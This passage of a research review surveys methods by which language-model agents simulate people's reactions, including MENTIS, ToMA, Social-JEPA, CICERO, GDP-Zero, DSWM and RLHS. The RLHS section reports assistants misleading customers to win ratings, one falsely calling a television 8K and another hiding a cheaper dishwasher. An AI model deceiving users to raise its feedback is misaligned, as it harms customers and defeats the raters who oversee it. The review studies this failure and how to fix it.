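Fei and Zhao (2026), in *Mental World Modeling*, divide the state into a physical part and a mental part, and do the same with each action. When someone speaks, the sound is the physical part of the action, and the reassurance, threat or apology is the mental part. Their model then makes two linked predictions:

T(s′ | s, a) = T_phy(s′_phy | s_phy, s_ment, a_phy) × T_ment(s′_ment | s_phy, s_ment, a_phy, a_ment)

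Here s is the current state, s′ the next state and a the action, while "phy" and "ment" mark their physical and mental parts. T is the probability of the next state. In one of Fei and Zhao's examples, Alice says "Don't worry" to Bob while she slides a newspaper over a folder. The physical prediction is that the newspaper covers the folder and Bob can hear her. The mental prediction is whether Bob feels reassured, becomes suspicious or notices nothing. The physical prediction leaves out the meaning of the action because wanting to comfort someone does not move anything until the person speaks or acts.

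The second prediction does include the meaning, which is a likely source of mistakes. Bob hears Alice's words but can't observe her intention. If the simulator assumes Bob receives the meaning Alice intended, every apology will sound sincere to the simulated reader, and the clinic's assistant will miss the misunderstandings it most needs to foresee.

Fei and Zhao built a system called MENTIS that makes these predictions with existing language models and no extra training. It has six stages:

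1. Turn the scene into a physical and a mental state.
2. Work out what the person whose decision is in question can see and infer.
3. Divide each candidate action into its physical and mental parts.
4. Predict the next state for every candidate.
5. Score each outcome for physical plausibility, consistency with the person's mind, and social appropriateness.
6. Choose the candidate with the highest weighted score, after setting any that fails a safety check to zero.

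MENTIS therefore compares several futures, while Foresee and Act revises one draft. In the tests, the candidates came from a multiple-choice question about what a character in the scene would or should do next. The scoring mixes what the character is likely to do with what would be appropriate. An angry man may be likely to shout, but MENTIS would give shouting a lower score because it is inappropriate. An assistant that needs to predict how an angry patient will respond could get a forecast that is too polite.

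Fei and Zhao tested eight models on scenes they built in text, pictures and video. All eight did best with the full method and worse without its mental part, and the benefit was largest in scenes between people. Fei and Zhao also replaced the output of individual stages with correct answers to see which stage limited performance. Most of the remaining gap to human performance came from stage four, predicting how the scene would change.

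This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that most errors came from misreading the scene. But their error analysis used questions about what characters believed after the events in a story, so it didn't require a forecast. An agent that simulates before acting has to both read the scene correctly and forecast the person's reaction, and Fei and Zhao's result suggests that much of the difficulty remains even with a good description of the present.

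Fei and Zhao consider their approach most useful for deciding when an agent should not act on its own. If the model cannot determine whether someone consents or is in distress, the agent can ask, wait or pass the decision to a person. For example, the clinic's assistant asks a nurse to phone the patient who is waiting for a biopsy result.

### Learning from simulated conversations

Simulating at every turn takes time. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes ToMA, a system that runs its simulations during training so that the finished agent does not have to.

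They illustrate it with two friends who are camping in the cold with one blanket, which one wants to keep and the other wants to share. Partway through the conversation, the model writes two hypotheses about what is in both friends' minds, and two things it could say under each. This gives four candidates. For each one, a simulation continues the conversation for up to four turns, with another language model playing the other friend. A third model then scores both friends from 0 to 10 on how far they achieved their goals, and takes the average:

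score = ½ (S_agent + S_partner)

Hwang and colleagues keep every candidate that scores at least 9, or the best one if none does. They then train the model to write those hypotheses and lines itself. In a later conversation, the model writes a hypothesis and speaks, without running a simulation.

This target is fairer than the one in Foresee and Act because it also counts the partner's goal. Both sides need at least 8 out of 10 to average 9, so an agent cannot reach the threshold just by taking the blanket. Hwang and colleagues look for hypotheses about the partner's mental state that help the agent reason about its partner and reach its goals, but they don't try to recover what the partner really thinks. A wrong guess can therefore become training data if it leads to a good conversation.

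They also tested ToMA in SOTOPIA. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, improved the most of the three models they trained. These are its scores on the hard set:

| Version | Goal (0 to 10) | Relationship (−5 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.22 | −1.59 |
| Original model, writes down mental states first | 4.80 | −0.52 |
| Trained on lines of dialogue only | 4.85 | −0.35 |
| Trained on mental states only | 5.06 | 0.33 |
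| ToMA, trained on both | 5.68 | 1.27 |

Writing down the mental states before speaking, with no training or look-ahead, gave about two-fifths of the gain in goal score. Training on dialogue alone gave only slightly more. The relationship score became positive only when training included mental states.

In this test, each agent talked to a copy of itself. When Hwang and colleagues paired ToMA with ordinary models, the pair usually did better than when the agent only wrote down mental states, but the agent itself did not always do better. With a 7-billion-parameter partner, for example, a 3-billion-parameter ToMA agent had a goal score of 3.95, compared with 4.35 for the untrained version that wrote down mental states. Longer simulations during training did not consistently help either. The average score on the hard set was 4.01 with four simulated turns, 4.24 with six and 4.06 with eight.

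Language models played every partner and did all the scoring. Hwang and colleagues had people check the main judge's explanations, and these reviewers considered them valid 93.3% of the time. This supports the scoring of those conversations, but it provides little evidence of how a person would have responded to the agent.

### Forecasting without writing the reply

The systems of Zhou, Fei and Hwang write their predictions as text. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's research on avatars, smart glasses and robots, and proposes that such agents learn a "mental world model" of their users. It argues that models trained to produce text or images include too much detail and miss what matters for planning. MIT Media Lab's *Interaction World Models* argues similarly about conversation, and adds that generating text is too slow for an agent that must compare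 several options before its next turn.

The Media Lab's crisis-support agent has to choose between strategies such as validating the caller's feelings and suggesting another way to look at the problem. The second may backfire if the caller is agitated and resistant, so the agent needs to predict how each strategy would affect her trust and mental load over the next three turns or so.

The lab's model, Social-JEPA, represents the current state of the conversation as an embedding, a list of numbers. It predicts how the embedding would change under each strategy, one turn at a time for several turns, without writing what anyone would say. An agent can then use model predictive control to pick the most promising strategy and plan again after the caller replies.

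The Media Lab reports that Social-JEPA forecast hidden states 2.8 to 3.9 times as accurately as models that generate text, and ran more than 1,000 times faster. By the fifth step, writing predictions as text had lost up to 100% of the useful signal. The lab used its own benchmark, which supplies the true hidden state, something nobody has for a real caller. The competing models had at most 350 million parameters, fewer than the smallest model that Zhou and colleagues tested with S³AP records. Tripling their size did not close the gap, but a far larger language model might lose less when it writes out its predictions.

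Social-JEPA is faster, but people cannot inspect its embeddings, and Zhou and colleagues chose a written record for S³AP partly so that people could check it. If S³AP mistook a caller's silence for calm, a supervisor on a crisis line could see the mistake in the record and step in, whereas Social-JEPA would show her only the strategy it recommended.

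## Comparing actions by several possible reactions

Foresee and Act predicts a single reaction to each draft. But the same person can reply to the same message in different ways, and an agent that considers only the likeliest reply can choose badly. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes a seller who can ask $90 or $80 for an item. The buyer accepts the $90 offer with probability 0.6 and the $80 offer with probability 0.9, and otherwise leaves. Acceptance is the likeliest reply to both offers, so a seller who predicts only one reply asks for $90.

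To take refusals into account, the seller multiplies the revenue from each reply by its probability and adds the results. The total is the expected value, which is the average the seller would earn over many such offers:

$90 offer: 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 0 = 54

$80 offer: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72

The seller should therefore ask for $80. The $90 offer would be better only if the buyer accepted it more than 80% of the time. The choice also depends on what happens after a refusal. A lost sale is worth zero in this example, but if the seller could then sell the item to someone else for $60, both offers would be worth $78. If the seller could get more than $60 from someone else, the $90 offer would be better. So the agent has to predict both how likely each reply is and what it would lead to.

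### Audiences and opponents

One early method chose a message by simulating several audiences. Liu, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 write three ordinary pieces of advice for a situation and one unorthodox one. GPT-4 then wrote three drafts for each of the ten ways to use one or two pieces of advice, making 30 drafts. It listed the relevant audiences, weighted each by importance, and played each in turn, comparing the drafts two at a time. A draft got one point for a win and half a point for a tie, and the method chose the draft with the highest weighted total.

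Liu and colleagues tested this in eight situations, including an airline's statement after a plane crash and an argument between spouses. They had 652 people in the UK rate the drafts from 0 (very bad for the speaker's goal) to 10 (very good). They report that the chosen drafts beat GPT-4's direct answers in all eight situations, but in their table the chosen drafts have lower ratings in two, a dating-app profile and a barista's conversation with a customer. The chosen drafts beat the answers GPT-4 gave using step-by-step reasoning in five situations.

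Comparing the chosen draft with the average of the 30 candidates shows how much the simulated audiences helped. In the plane crash situation, the chosen draft scored 7.95, while the average was 6.03. But in three situations the chosen draft scored slightly below average. Two of these involved dating, where the simulated audience agreed with the human raters on only 41% and 43% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. In the third, GPT-4 favored offering to promote an artisan on social media in exchange for a discount on a vase. People rated drafts with this offer 5.56 on average, compared with 6.20 for the others.

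The human raters were imagining their reactions too, since none of them was on the date or in the shop. Voting also doesn't account for how strongly an audience feels, so a draft that slightly pleases most audiences can win even if it appals one. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, describe the design as five separate roles: adviser, generator, profiler, simulator and aggregator. A designer could therefore replace the vote with a rule that rejects any draft that appals an audience, without changing the other four roles.

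Votes show which draft an audience prefers, but not how likely any particular reaction is. Meta's agent CICERO estimated such probabilities in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once, and nobody has to keep a promise. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) explains that CICERO predicted how likely every other player was to make each possible move. It based these predictions on the board and the conversations so far, and considered both how strong a move was and how often people made it. It then chose the best action for itself.

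CICERO also chose a move to seek from its negotiating partner. It picked the move with the highest expected value for CICERO from those the partner was likely to make. A language model turned CICERO's planned move and the partner's into a message, and filters removed messages that were nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or strategically poor. CICERO planned again whenever it sent or received a message. It chose moves first and then generated messages to bring them about, whereas the clinic's assistant starts with possible messages.

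Predicting people well required human data. Bakhtin and colleagues had earlier trained an agent through self-play, but it did poorly against people, even in a version of Diplomacy without conversation, because it didn't play the way human allies expected. For CICERO, they penalised play that strayed too far from human behaviour. An agent that rehearses only with copies of itself could have the same problem in other settings.

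CICERO played 40 games of Diplomacy in an anonymous online league, scoring more than twice the human players' average and ranking in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. This is stronger evidence than a test against simulated partners, although the score does not measure how accurate the individual predictions were. Diplomacy also has fixed rules, and Bakhtin and colleagues had records of 125,261 earlier games to learn from, while a clinic has nothing comparable for the messages it might send.

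### Searching ahead in a conversation

CICERO planned moves on a board. Yu, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, applied look-ahead to the conversation itself. Their system, GDP-Zero, tries to persuade someone to donate to the charity Save the Children. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play Go, which builds a tree of possible futures and spends most of its effort on promising branches. One language model plays both sides of the simulated conversation. Each search has four steps:

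1. Follow the branches that best combine a high estimated value with few visits so far.
2. At the end of the branch, sample 15 suggestions for the next kind of conversational move, such as proposing a donation.
3. Ask the simulated user whether they would like to donate, sample ten answers, score each from −1 (refusal) to 1 (donation), and take the average.
4. Use this average to update the estimate for every move along the path.

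The update keeps a running average:

Q ← Q + (v − Q) / N

Here Q is the estimated value of a move, v is the new score, and N is the number of times the search has tried the move, including this one. If a move averaged 0.2 over four tries and scores 0.7 on the fifth, its estimate rises to 0.3. After the last search, GDP-Zero picks the move it has tried most often and the wording with the highest estimated value, though that estimate may be too high.

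Conversation is harder to search than Go because a move doesn't determine what comes next. An ordinary tree search would store one simulated reply to each move. If that reply were odd, everything the search built on it would be misleading. GDP-Zero's branches therefore represent sequences of moves without fixed wording, and the search keeps generating new versions of the conversation, up to three for each point in the tree. When Yu and colleagues tested the system with different parts removed, persuasiveness fell most without this feature.

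Searching takes time. With five searches per turn, GDP-Zero took 18 seconds to reply, and ChatGPT, acting as judge, preferred GDP-Zero's reply to an unplanned one in 50.7% of comparisons, which is close to chance. With 50 searches, ChatGPT preferred GDP-Zero's replies in 59.3% of comparisons, but each turn took more than 12 minutes.

For conversations with people, Yu and colleagues used ten searches, which took about 35 seconds. Forty people talked to GDP-Zero and 35 talked to ChatGPT alone. GDP-Zero received higher ratings for being convincing (4.38 against 4.10 out of 5) and lower ratings for being manipulative (2.29 against 2.96). The probability of donating was 0.79 with GDP-Zero and 0.73 with ChatGPT, but Yu and colleagues do not mark this difference as statistically significant.

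### Fifty replies to the same action

Pham and colleagues do the repeated simulation during training, so the finished agent needs only one prediction for each candidate action. Their model is called the Distributional Social World Model (DSWM).

To collect training data, researchers pause a simulated interaction and save its complete state. They run the same candidate action from that state 50 times, letting the simulated counterparts respond each time. For some saved states, they continue every run to the end of the interaction to get final outcomes as well as immediate ones. They score each run on measures such as revenue, goal completion or trust.

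Pham and colleagues then group the 50 replies. They first separate different kinds of act, so that an acceptance never shares a group with a counteroffer, however similar the wording. Within each kind, they group replies with similar meanings. The largest groups each keep one real reply as an example, and all remaining replies go into a residual group without an example. The calculation for an action a is then:

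p(k) = n(k) / 50

v(a) = Σ p(k) × μ(k)

Here n(k) is the number of runs in group k, p(k) is the group's probability, and μ(k) is the average outcome of its runs. Σ is the sum over all groups, including the residual one. If 45 of 50 buyers accept the $80 offer and 5 leave, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the average revenues are $80 and $0, and v(a) is $72. Adding up the revenue from all 50 runs and dividing by 50 gives the same average, so grouping the replies doesn't change it.

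The saved state includes the counterparts' private goals, so a set of 50 runs shows how much a reply varies when those goals stay fixed. DSWM is given only what the agent can see, which doesn't include the goals. It therefore has to learn from many different sets how much uncertainty to add to account for the unknown goals.

DSWM is a small language model with 4 billion parameters. Pham and colleagues first used supervised training on 12,247 examples to teach it to write out the groups, probabilities and outcomes. This training can penalise a correct prediction for using different words or grouping the replies differently, so they added reinforcement learning, which rewards predictions based on a comparison with the original 50 runs. The largest part of the reward is for accurate probabilities. If 90% of buyers accepted and the model predicted 70%, it would lose a fifth of that part. The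 next largest part is for accurate outcomes. The rest is for including the replies that occurred, leaving out those that did not, and avoiding near-duplicates.

When the agent has to act, it proposes up to four candidates, and DSWM normally predicts four groups of replies for each. Two filters then narrow the choice:

- **Constraints:** remove a candidate if its expected cost, such as the risk of a privacy violation, is more than 0.02 above the lowest cost among the candidates, on a scale from 0 to 1.
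- **Dominance:** remove a candidate if another is at least as good on every measure that counts and better on at least one.

For each candidate action, the agent sees the expected outcomes and the text of the two most likely replies, with their probabilities. It chooses a candidate that has passed both filters and, unlike the agent in Foresee and Act, carries it out unchanged.

### Tests in five simulated environments

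Pham and colleagues tested DSWM on new scenarios from three environments it had trained on: haggling with restaurants and home contractors, SOTOPIA, and AgentSense, which uses scenes based on film and television scripts. They also tested it on two environments that were new to it: ProMediate, in which the agent mediates a dispute, and SOTOPIA-ToM, in which several characters have to share useful information without revealing secrets. The language models that played the characters had not been used to produce the training data.

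In the haggling environment, the program calculates directly how much a customer gained from a deal. These are the average results when the agent played the customer:

| Method | Customer's gain |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 179.98 |
| Foresee and Act | 188.03 |
| Choice among candidates, without predictions | 195.46 |
| One predicted reply per candidate | 206.05 |
| Expected outcomes only, without replies | 208.68 |
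| GDP-Zero | 239.25 |
| 30 sampled replies per candidate | 255.56 |
| DSWM, supervised training only | 261.28 |
| DSWM, with reinforcement learning | 272.82 |

The 30 sampled replies came from a model the same size as DSWM that was trained to predict one reply at a time. Its mistakes recur across the samples, which may be why DSWM could do better with a single prediction. DSWM also took less time and generated less text. In SOTOPIA, it took 1.3 seconds and 812 tokens (the small chunks of text that language models produce) for each candidate, compared with 6.2 seconds and 13,140 tokens for 30 samples.

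Across the five environments, DSWM had the best average on 13 of 15 metrics. Some metrics overlap, so these are not 13 independent successes. For example, the overall SOTOPIA score includes the goal score, which is also one of the 15. The full version of DSWM also had an advantage because it was trained with reinforcement learning and the competing predictors were not. But the version with only supervised training still beat 30 sampled replies on all 15 metrics, although one pair of scores was almost equal, at 0.2173 and 0.2160.

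DSWM did worse than another method or its own earlier version on two measures. Its score for accuracy of information in AgentSense was 0.88, compared with 0.95 for Foresee and Act and 0.91 for a single predicted reply. In SOTOPIA-ToM, reinforcement learning raised its rate of critical privacy violations from 0.228 to 0.245. That was still well below the 0.349 of the agent alone, but privacy was the only measure in any of the five environments to which the constraint filter applied. Pham and colleagues warn that the filters "are not safety mechanisms".

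They also removed parts of the prediction to see which ones mattered. When the agent used only the most likely reply, the main score fell in all five environments, and the customer's gain dropped from 272.82 to 243.85. Treating all the predicted replies as equally likely also lowered every main score. The customer's gain fell to 254.60, but the SOTOPIA goal score hardly changed, from 8.21 to 8.16. So both the alternative replies and their probabilities helped, though the probabilities helped more in some environments than in others.

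Seeing the wording of the replies also helped the agent. In AgentSense, its goal score was 0.72 when it saw everything, 0.63 without the text of the replies and 0.60 with the expected outcomes alone. The wording made no difference in haggling, where the dominance filter considered only the payoff and usually left the agent with one candidate.

All the simulated people in these tests were language models, and so were most of the judges. Only the haggling results and the AgentSense information scores did not depend on a judge's opinion. One of the researchers rated 400 conversations, and the correlations with the judge model's ratings ranged from 0.68 to 0.76, which indicates partial agreement. Pham and colleagues have not tested DSWM with people. They also did not check, even with language models, whether replies to which it assigns a 10% probability occur about 10% of the time.

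### When the average hides a rare harm

Two actions can have the same expected value but very different risks, and better predictions would not fix this. The following example and its numbers were invented for this report. The clinic's assistant has two drafts for the patient whose appointment it has cancelled. Draft A apologises and offers an evening slot. Draft B adds that the doctor wants to discuss her test results soon, which would lead nearly all patients to rebook but would terrify a few. The designers score a rebooking as 10, no reply as 0 and severe distress as −100.

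| Reaction | Score | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebooks | 10 | 78% | 98% |
| Does not reply | 0 | 22% | 0% |
| Severe distress | −100 | 0% | 2% |
| **Expected score** | | **7.8** | **7.8** |

The two drafts have the same average score, so a rule that maximises the average cannot decide between them. If the clinic sent each draft to 1,000 patients, B would bring 200 more rebookings and cause severe distress to 20 people. Under these scores, ten extra rebookings offset one case of severe distress, even though the benefit and the harm go to different people. If the designers scored distress as −90, B would have the higher average.

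A worst-case rule compares only the worst outcome of each draft, which is 0 for A and −100 for B, so it chooses A. A cap on the probability of harm rejects any draft whose chance of severe distress is above a limit, then picks the draft with the best average from the rest. With a limit of 1%, this rule also chooses A, but with a limit of 5%, both drafts pass and remain tied.

The worst-case rule and the cap can also give different results. Suppose that A also has a 0.1% chance of causing severe distress, and that its chance of getting no reply falls to 21.9%. Its expected score is now 7.7, which is lower than B's. The worst outcome is −100 for both drafts, so the worst-case rule can't separate them, but the 1% cap still selects A. This matters in practice because almost any message to a large enough group could badly upset someone, and a simulator that samples enough reactions will probably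 find such a reaction to every draft. Sending nothing has a bad worst case too, since the patient might travel to the clinic for an appointment that no longer exists.

Both the worst-case rule and the cap depend on rare reactions, which a small number of simulations may miss. Even if the simulated patient reacted exactly like the real one, 50 runs of draft B would contain no case of severe distress 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). B would then appear to have an expected score of 10 and would easily beat A. Fifty runs also can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk, because one case in 50 is already 2%. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1%, the assistant would need about 300 runs with no cases.

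Grouping the replies can hide the harm even when it appears in one of them. If one distressed reply ended up in DSWM's residual group with four replies that scored 0, the group's average would be −20. The draft's overall average would still be right, but a worst-case rule applied to the groups would use −20 instead of −100. The agent would also be unable to read the distressed reply, because the residual group does not keep an example.

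Designers could avoid this by making severe distress a separate outcome measure, scored 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not, so that its expected value is the probability of severe distress. But the constraint filter that Pham and colleagues used would still let draft B through, because its risk of 0.02 is at most 0.02 above draft A's. The filter also compares drafts only with each other, so they would all pass if each had a 30% chance of causing severe distress. A fixed cap of 1% would reject them all, and the assistant would have to ask a nurse to call.

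## Simulating long-run effects and training on simulated people

Pham and colleagues' simulations end when the conversation does, but months later the advice can affect people who took no part in the conversation. Suppose a clinic manager asks an AI assistant whether to charge patients for missed appointments. A simulation of the conversation might show that the manager would welcome a yes, but it would leave out the patients who stop booking because they can't risk the fee.

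### From a piece of advice to a graph of events

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, have a language model project what might happen if someone followed an assistant's advice. The method has six steps:

1. Starting from the user's request and the draft answer, the model lists events that the advice could cause, then events that those could cause, and so on. It finishes each level before going deeper, which is called breadth-first search. Several events can lead to the same later event, so the result is a graph.
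2. The model labels each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and its timing as days, months or years away.
3. The search stops at a set depth, or when all the events on the newest level are unlikely.
4. The model ranks the events by likelihood and severity, keeps the top ones, and names the groups of people that each would help or harm.
5. For each group, the model describes how the event would affect them and what would worry them.
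6. The assistant receives these descriptions with a summary of the main events, and rewrites its answer.

For the clinic, the first level might include fewer missed appointments. A few levels down, low-income patients might stop booking, and some might get a diagnosis too late. The assistant could then advise the manager to try reminders before fees.

The likelihood labels are hard to use for weighing one outcome against another. Each gives the likelihood of an event assuming the earlier events in its chain have happened. If each of five events has a 70% chance once the previous one has occurred, the chance of reaching the fifth is about 17% (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), yet the model might label all five "high". Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model the uncertainty of whole chains, so an agent could not calculate an expected value from the graph.

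They also argue that the projecting model doesn't have to share human values, because it only infers what would happen. That is true when the model lists events, but it also rates their severity and picks which groups to consult. A model that overlooked patients on low incomes would produce reassuring feedback about the fee.

### How well the projections worked

To test whether the method detects subtle harm, Sun and colleagues built a set of 100 prompts on topics such as education, work and relationships. No prompt is openly harmful, but acting on the answer could cause harm. They report that the method improved on others by more than 20% in identifying the harmful prompts. A language model wrote the prompts and suggested long-term consequences for each, and human annotators checked whether the reasoning made sense before assigning the labels. The test therefore covers harms that a language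 model can generate and a person finds plausible, which may differ from the harms that would occur.

Sun and colleagues also compared answers to 100 prompts from each of three existing safety benchmarks. GPT-4o judged which of two answers was better, and the order was swapped to avoid favouring one position. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the projection method won. Best-of-N means generating several answers and choosing one. In a debate, several copies of a model criticise each other's answers.

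| Answering model | Compared with | AdvBench | SafeRLHF | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | Step-by-step reasoning | 95% | 83% | 61% |
| Vicuna 13B | Best-of-N | 95% | 77% | 52% |
| Vicuna 13B | Debate | 92% | 76% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Step-by-step reasoning | 99% | 71% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Best-of-N | 99% | 62% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Debate | 99% | 61% | 50% |

The projection method had its weakest results on WildGuardMix, where it lost about 40% of those comparisons when using GPT-4o-mini. Sun and colleagues attribute this to prompts that hide a harmful request inside a long, innocent-looking story, which makes the projection less accurate.

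The high scores on AdvBench provide little evidence about long-run effects, because its prompts are direct requests for harmful things, which a model can recognize as harmful without projecting events years ahead. The Vicuna model was also a version marketed as "uncensored", and GPT-4o-mini generated the projections for it, so some of the improvement may have come from using a stronger model. When GPT-4o-mini did both jobs, the method still won more comparisons than it lost, but its margin on SafeRLHF was smaller.

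Sun and colleagues compared the projections with history in only one case. They wrote a request from an engineer who wants software that detects emissions tests and adjusts the engine, as in the Volkswagen scandal, but left out the names and dates. The assistant first offered to help. The projection then included a legal investigation and a public outcry, and in its revised answer the assistant advised against the plan. But the model's training data probably included the scandal, and the scheme is distinctive enough to recognize without the names. A fairer test would use events from after the model's training ended.

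Of the errors in projected events, 71.6% were causal, meaning that an event did not follow properly from what came before it. Only 1.4% were factual. Even a good projection doesn't guarantee a good answer. In one example, a user planning to rob a shop asked how long his cousin should wait in the car. The model predicted the harms reasonably well, but its rewritten answer contained both a plea to reconsider and advice to keep the wait as short as possible.

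### Feedback after the consequences

Developers can also use projected consequences to train an assistant. Many use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate answers and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. People usually give this feedback as soon as the conversation ends. If the assistant has helped them choose a television, they haven't watched it yet, so their rating depends on how good they expect it to be. The assistant can therefore raise its rating by making them too optimistic.

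Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate what the customer would buy and how it would turn out, and show the evaluator the result before asking for feedback. They call this hindsight simulation. In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback estimate:

immediate: E[U(s)], with s drawn from the user's beliefs

hindsight: E[U(s)], with s drawn from the world model

Here s is the state of the world, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needs. U(s) is how much the customer would benefit in that state, and E is the average over possible states. The assistant can change the customer's beliefs by talking to her, but not the world model's prediction of what a given television will do, as long as the designers keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt. Even an inaccurate world model therefore removes much of the assistant's incentive to lie about the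 product.

Liang and colleagues also prove that simulating further ahead makes hindsight feedback more accurate. If the simulation stops after N steps, its estimate of the difference in benefit between two assistants can be wrong by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each step counts compared with the one before, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards at each step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the error can reach 3.1 when the simulation stops after 10 steps but stays below 0.05 when it stops after 50. This limit covers only what happens after the simulation stops and assumes that the simulated steps are right.

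In the experiments, a customer chose among three products, restaurants or courses, and had to ask the assistant about their features. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price paid. In one example, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Two models had it, priced at $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the cheaper one would score 1 and buying the more expensive one would score 0.77. The assistant trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 set with no listed resolution and claimed it was 8K.

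A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and gave the feedback in both kinds of training, so even the RLHF version learned from simulated people. These are the results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting:

| When the feedback came | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Customer's benefit (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
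| After outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the assistant trained on immediate feedback were almost completely satisfied, yet they would have been better off buying nothing. The assistant's own model simulated outcomes less accurately than the larger one, but hindsight still helped.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, questioned one of the assistants and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the assistant before and after buyers learned whether their item met the requirement, and buyers could then return it.

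| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the assistants apart before they knew the outcome, which supports the argument against immediate ratings. But nobody actually bought a television, and the researchers had chosen the requirement. The result applies to questions with a checkable answer and may not extend to advice whose effects depend on the person's life.

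In a separate check, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 participants in all ten scenarios. But with so few scenarios, a model that matched the majority only 80% of the time would still get all ten right about one time in nine.

Hindsight also fails when the simulated outcome leaves something out. In the main version, the customer learns about the item she bought but not about the others. In one case, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks a customer wanted, one at $770 and one at $950. The assistant trained with hindsight told her that only the $950 one had them. She bought it, found the racks, and never learned that she had overpaid. Similarly, a patient happy with next week's appointment may not know that the clinic had one free tomorrow.

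### Practising with simulated users

Hindsight simulation covers what happens after a conversation. Another approach simulates the rest of the conversation, so that training can reward an answer for what it leads to. For example, a clarifying question would get little reward if judged alone, because it doesn't solve the user's problem yet.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, train an assistant with a user simulator that knows the user's goal, which the assistant has to discover. After each candidate answer, the simulator and the assistant continue the conversation for a few turns, and the answer receives the average score of these continuations:

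reward = E[task score − length penalty + interactivity score]

The task score measures how well the conversation achieves the user's goal, for example by solving a maths problem. The length penalty grows with how much text the user must read and write, up to a maximum of 1. A language model gives the interactivity score. Simulating whole conversations would take a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues limited how many turns ahead they simulated, and found that two turns gave a good balance between benefit and computation.

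In one example, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words. One answer supplies complete code but assumes the user wants common words removed, and another first asks what the user needs. A judge that scored immediate helpfulness rated the complete code higher. Simulating how each conversation would continue reversed the ranking, because the questions led to code that worked.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on writing, coding and maths tasks, with GPT-4o-mini playing the users. They report that task performance improved by an average of 18.5% over the best untrained version, which already had instructions to ask questions. This gain is relative, and the starting scores were low. In maths, for example, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. Interactivity improved much more, by 46.3%, but training had rewarded it directly.

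In another test, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the assistants over at least eight turns. Users of the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the untrained one and spent 10.4% less time. One user of the untrained model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while a user of the trained model said it asked for information they had already given.

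A test on questions from another domain shows the same trade-off. A version trained on coding asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. An assistant like this might ask a patient which day suits her just after she has told it.

### Changing only the simulated user

Wu and colleagues showed that training with a simulator can help, but not how much the benefit depends on the simulator. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B. They varied only the simulated user, keeping the reward, judges and training method the same.

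All four main simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three had instructions to play a human user. The simplest wrote the whole user side of the conversation, another began with a real user's first message, and the third also had a randomly chosen personality, such as being impatient. For the fourth, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the user side of about 269,000 real chatbot conversations, from a collection called WildChat, so that it would write as users do.

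Each simulated conversation lasted up to five turns. Two judge models received the user's goal and scored the whole conversation, while the assistant received only the user's messages. Suh and colleagues then tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and other judge models check it against a list of requirements.

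| Simulated user in training | Wins against the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% |
| Role-play throughout | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play after a real first message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play with varied personalities | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 68.4% | 61.5% |

More realistic role-play helped, but fine-tuning on real users helped more. WildBench may somewhat favour the fine-tuned simulator because the benchmark's conversations come from the same source as the simulator's training data, although no conversation appears in both.

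The test with people did not have this problem. On the research platform Prolific, 283 participants each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement over at least five turns. At each turn, they saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose one, and continued from it. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

- The assistant trained with the simplest role-playing user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant (46.5% to 54.9%).
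- The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% against the untrained assistant (54.3% to 61.8%).
- It won 57.3% against the assistant trained with role-play (53.4% to 61.1%).

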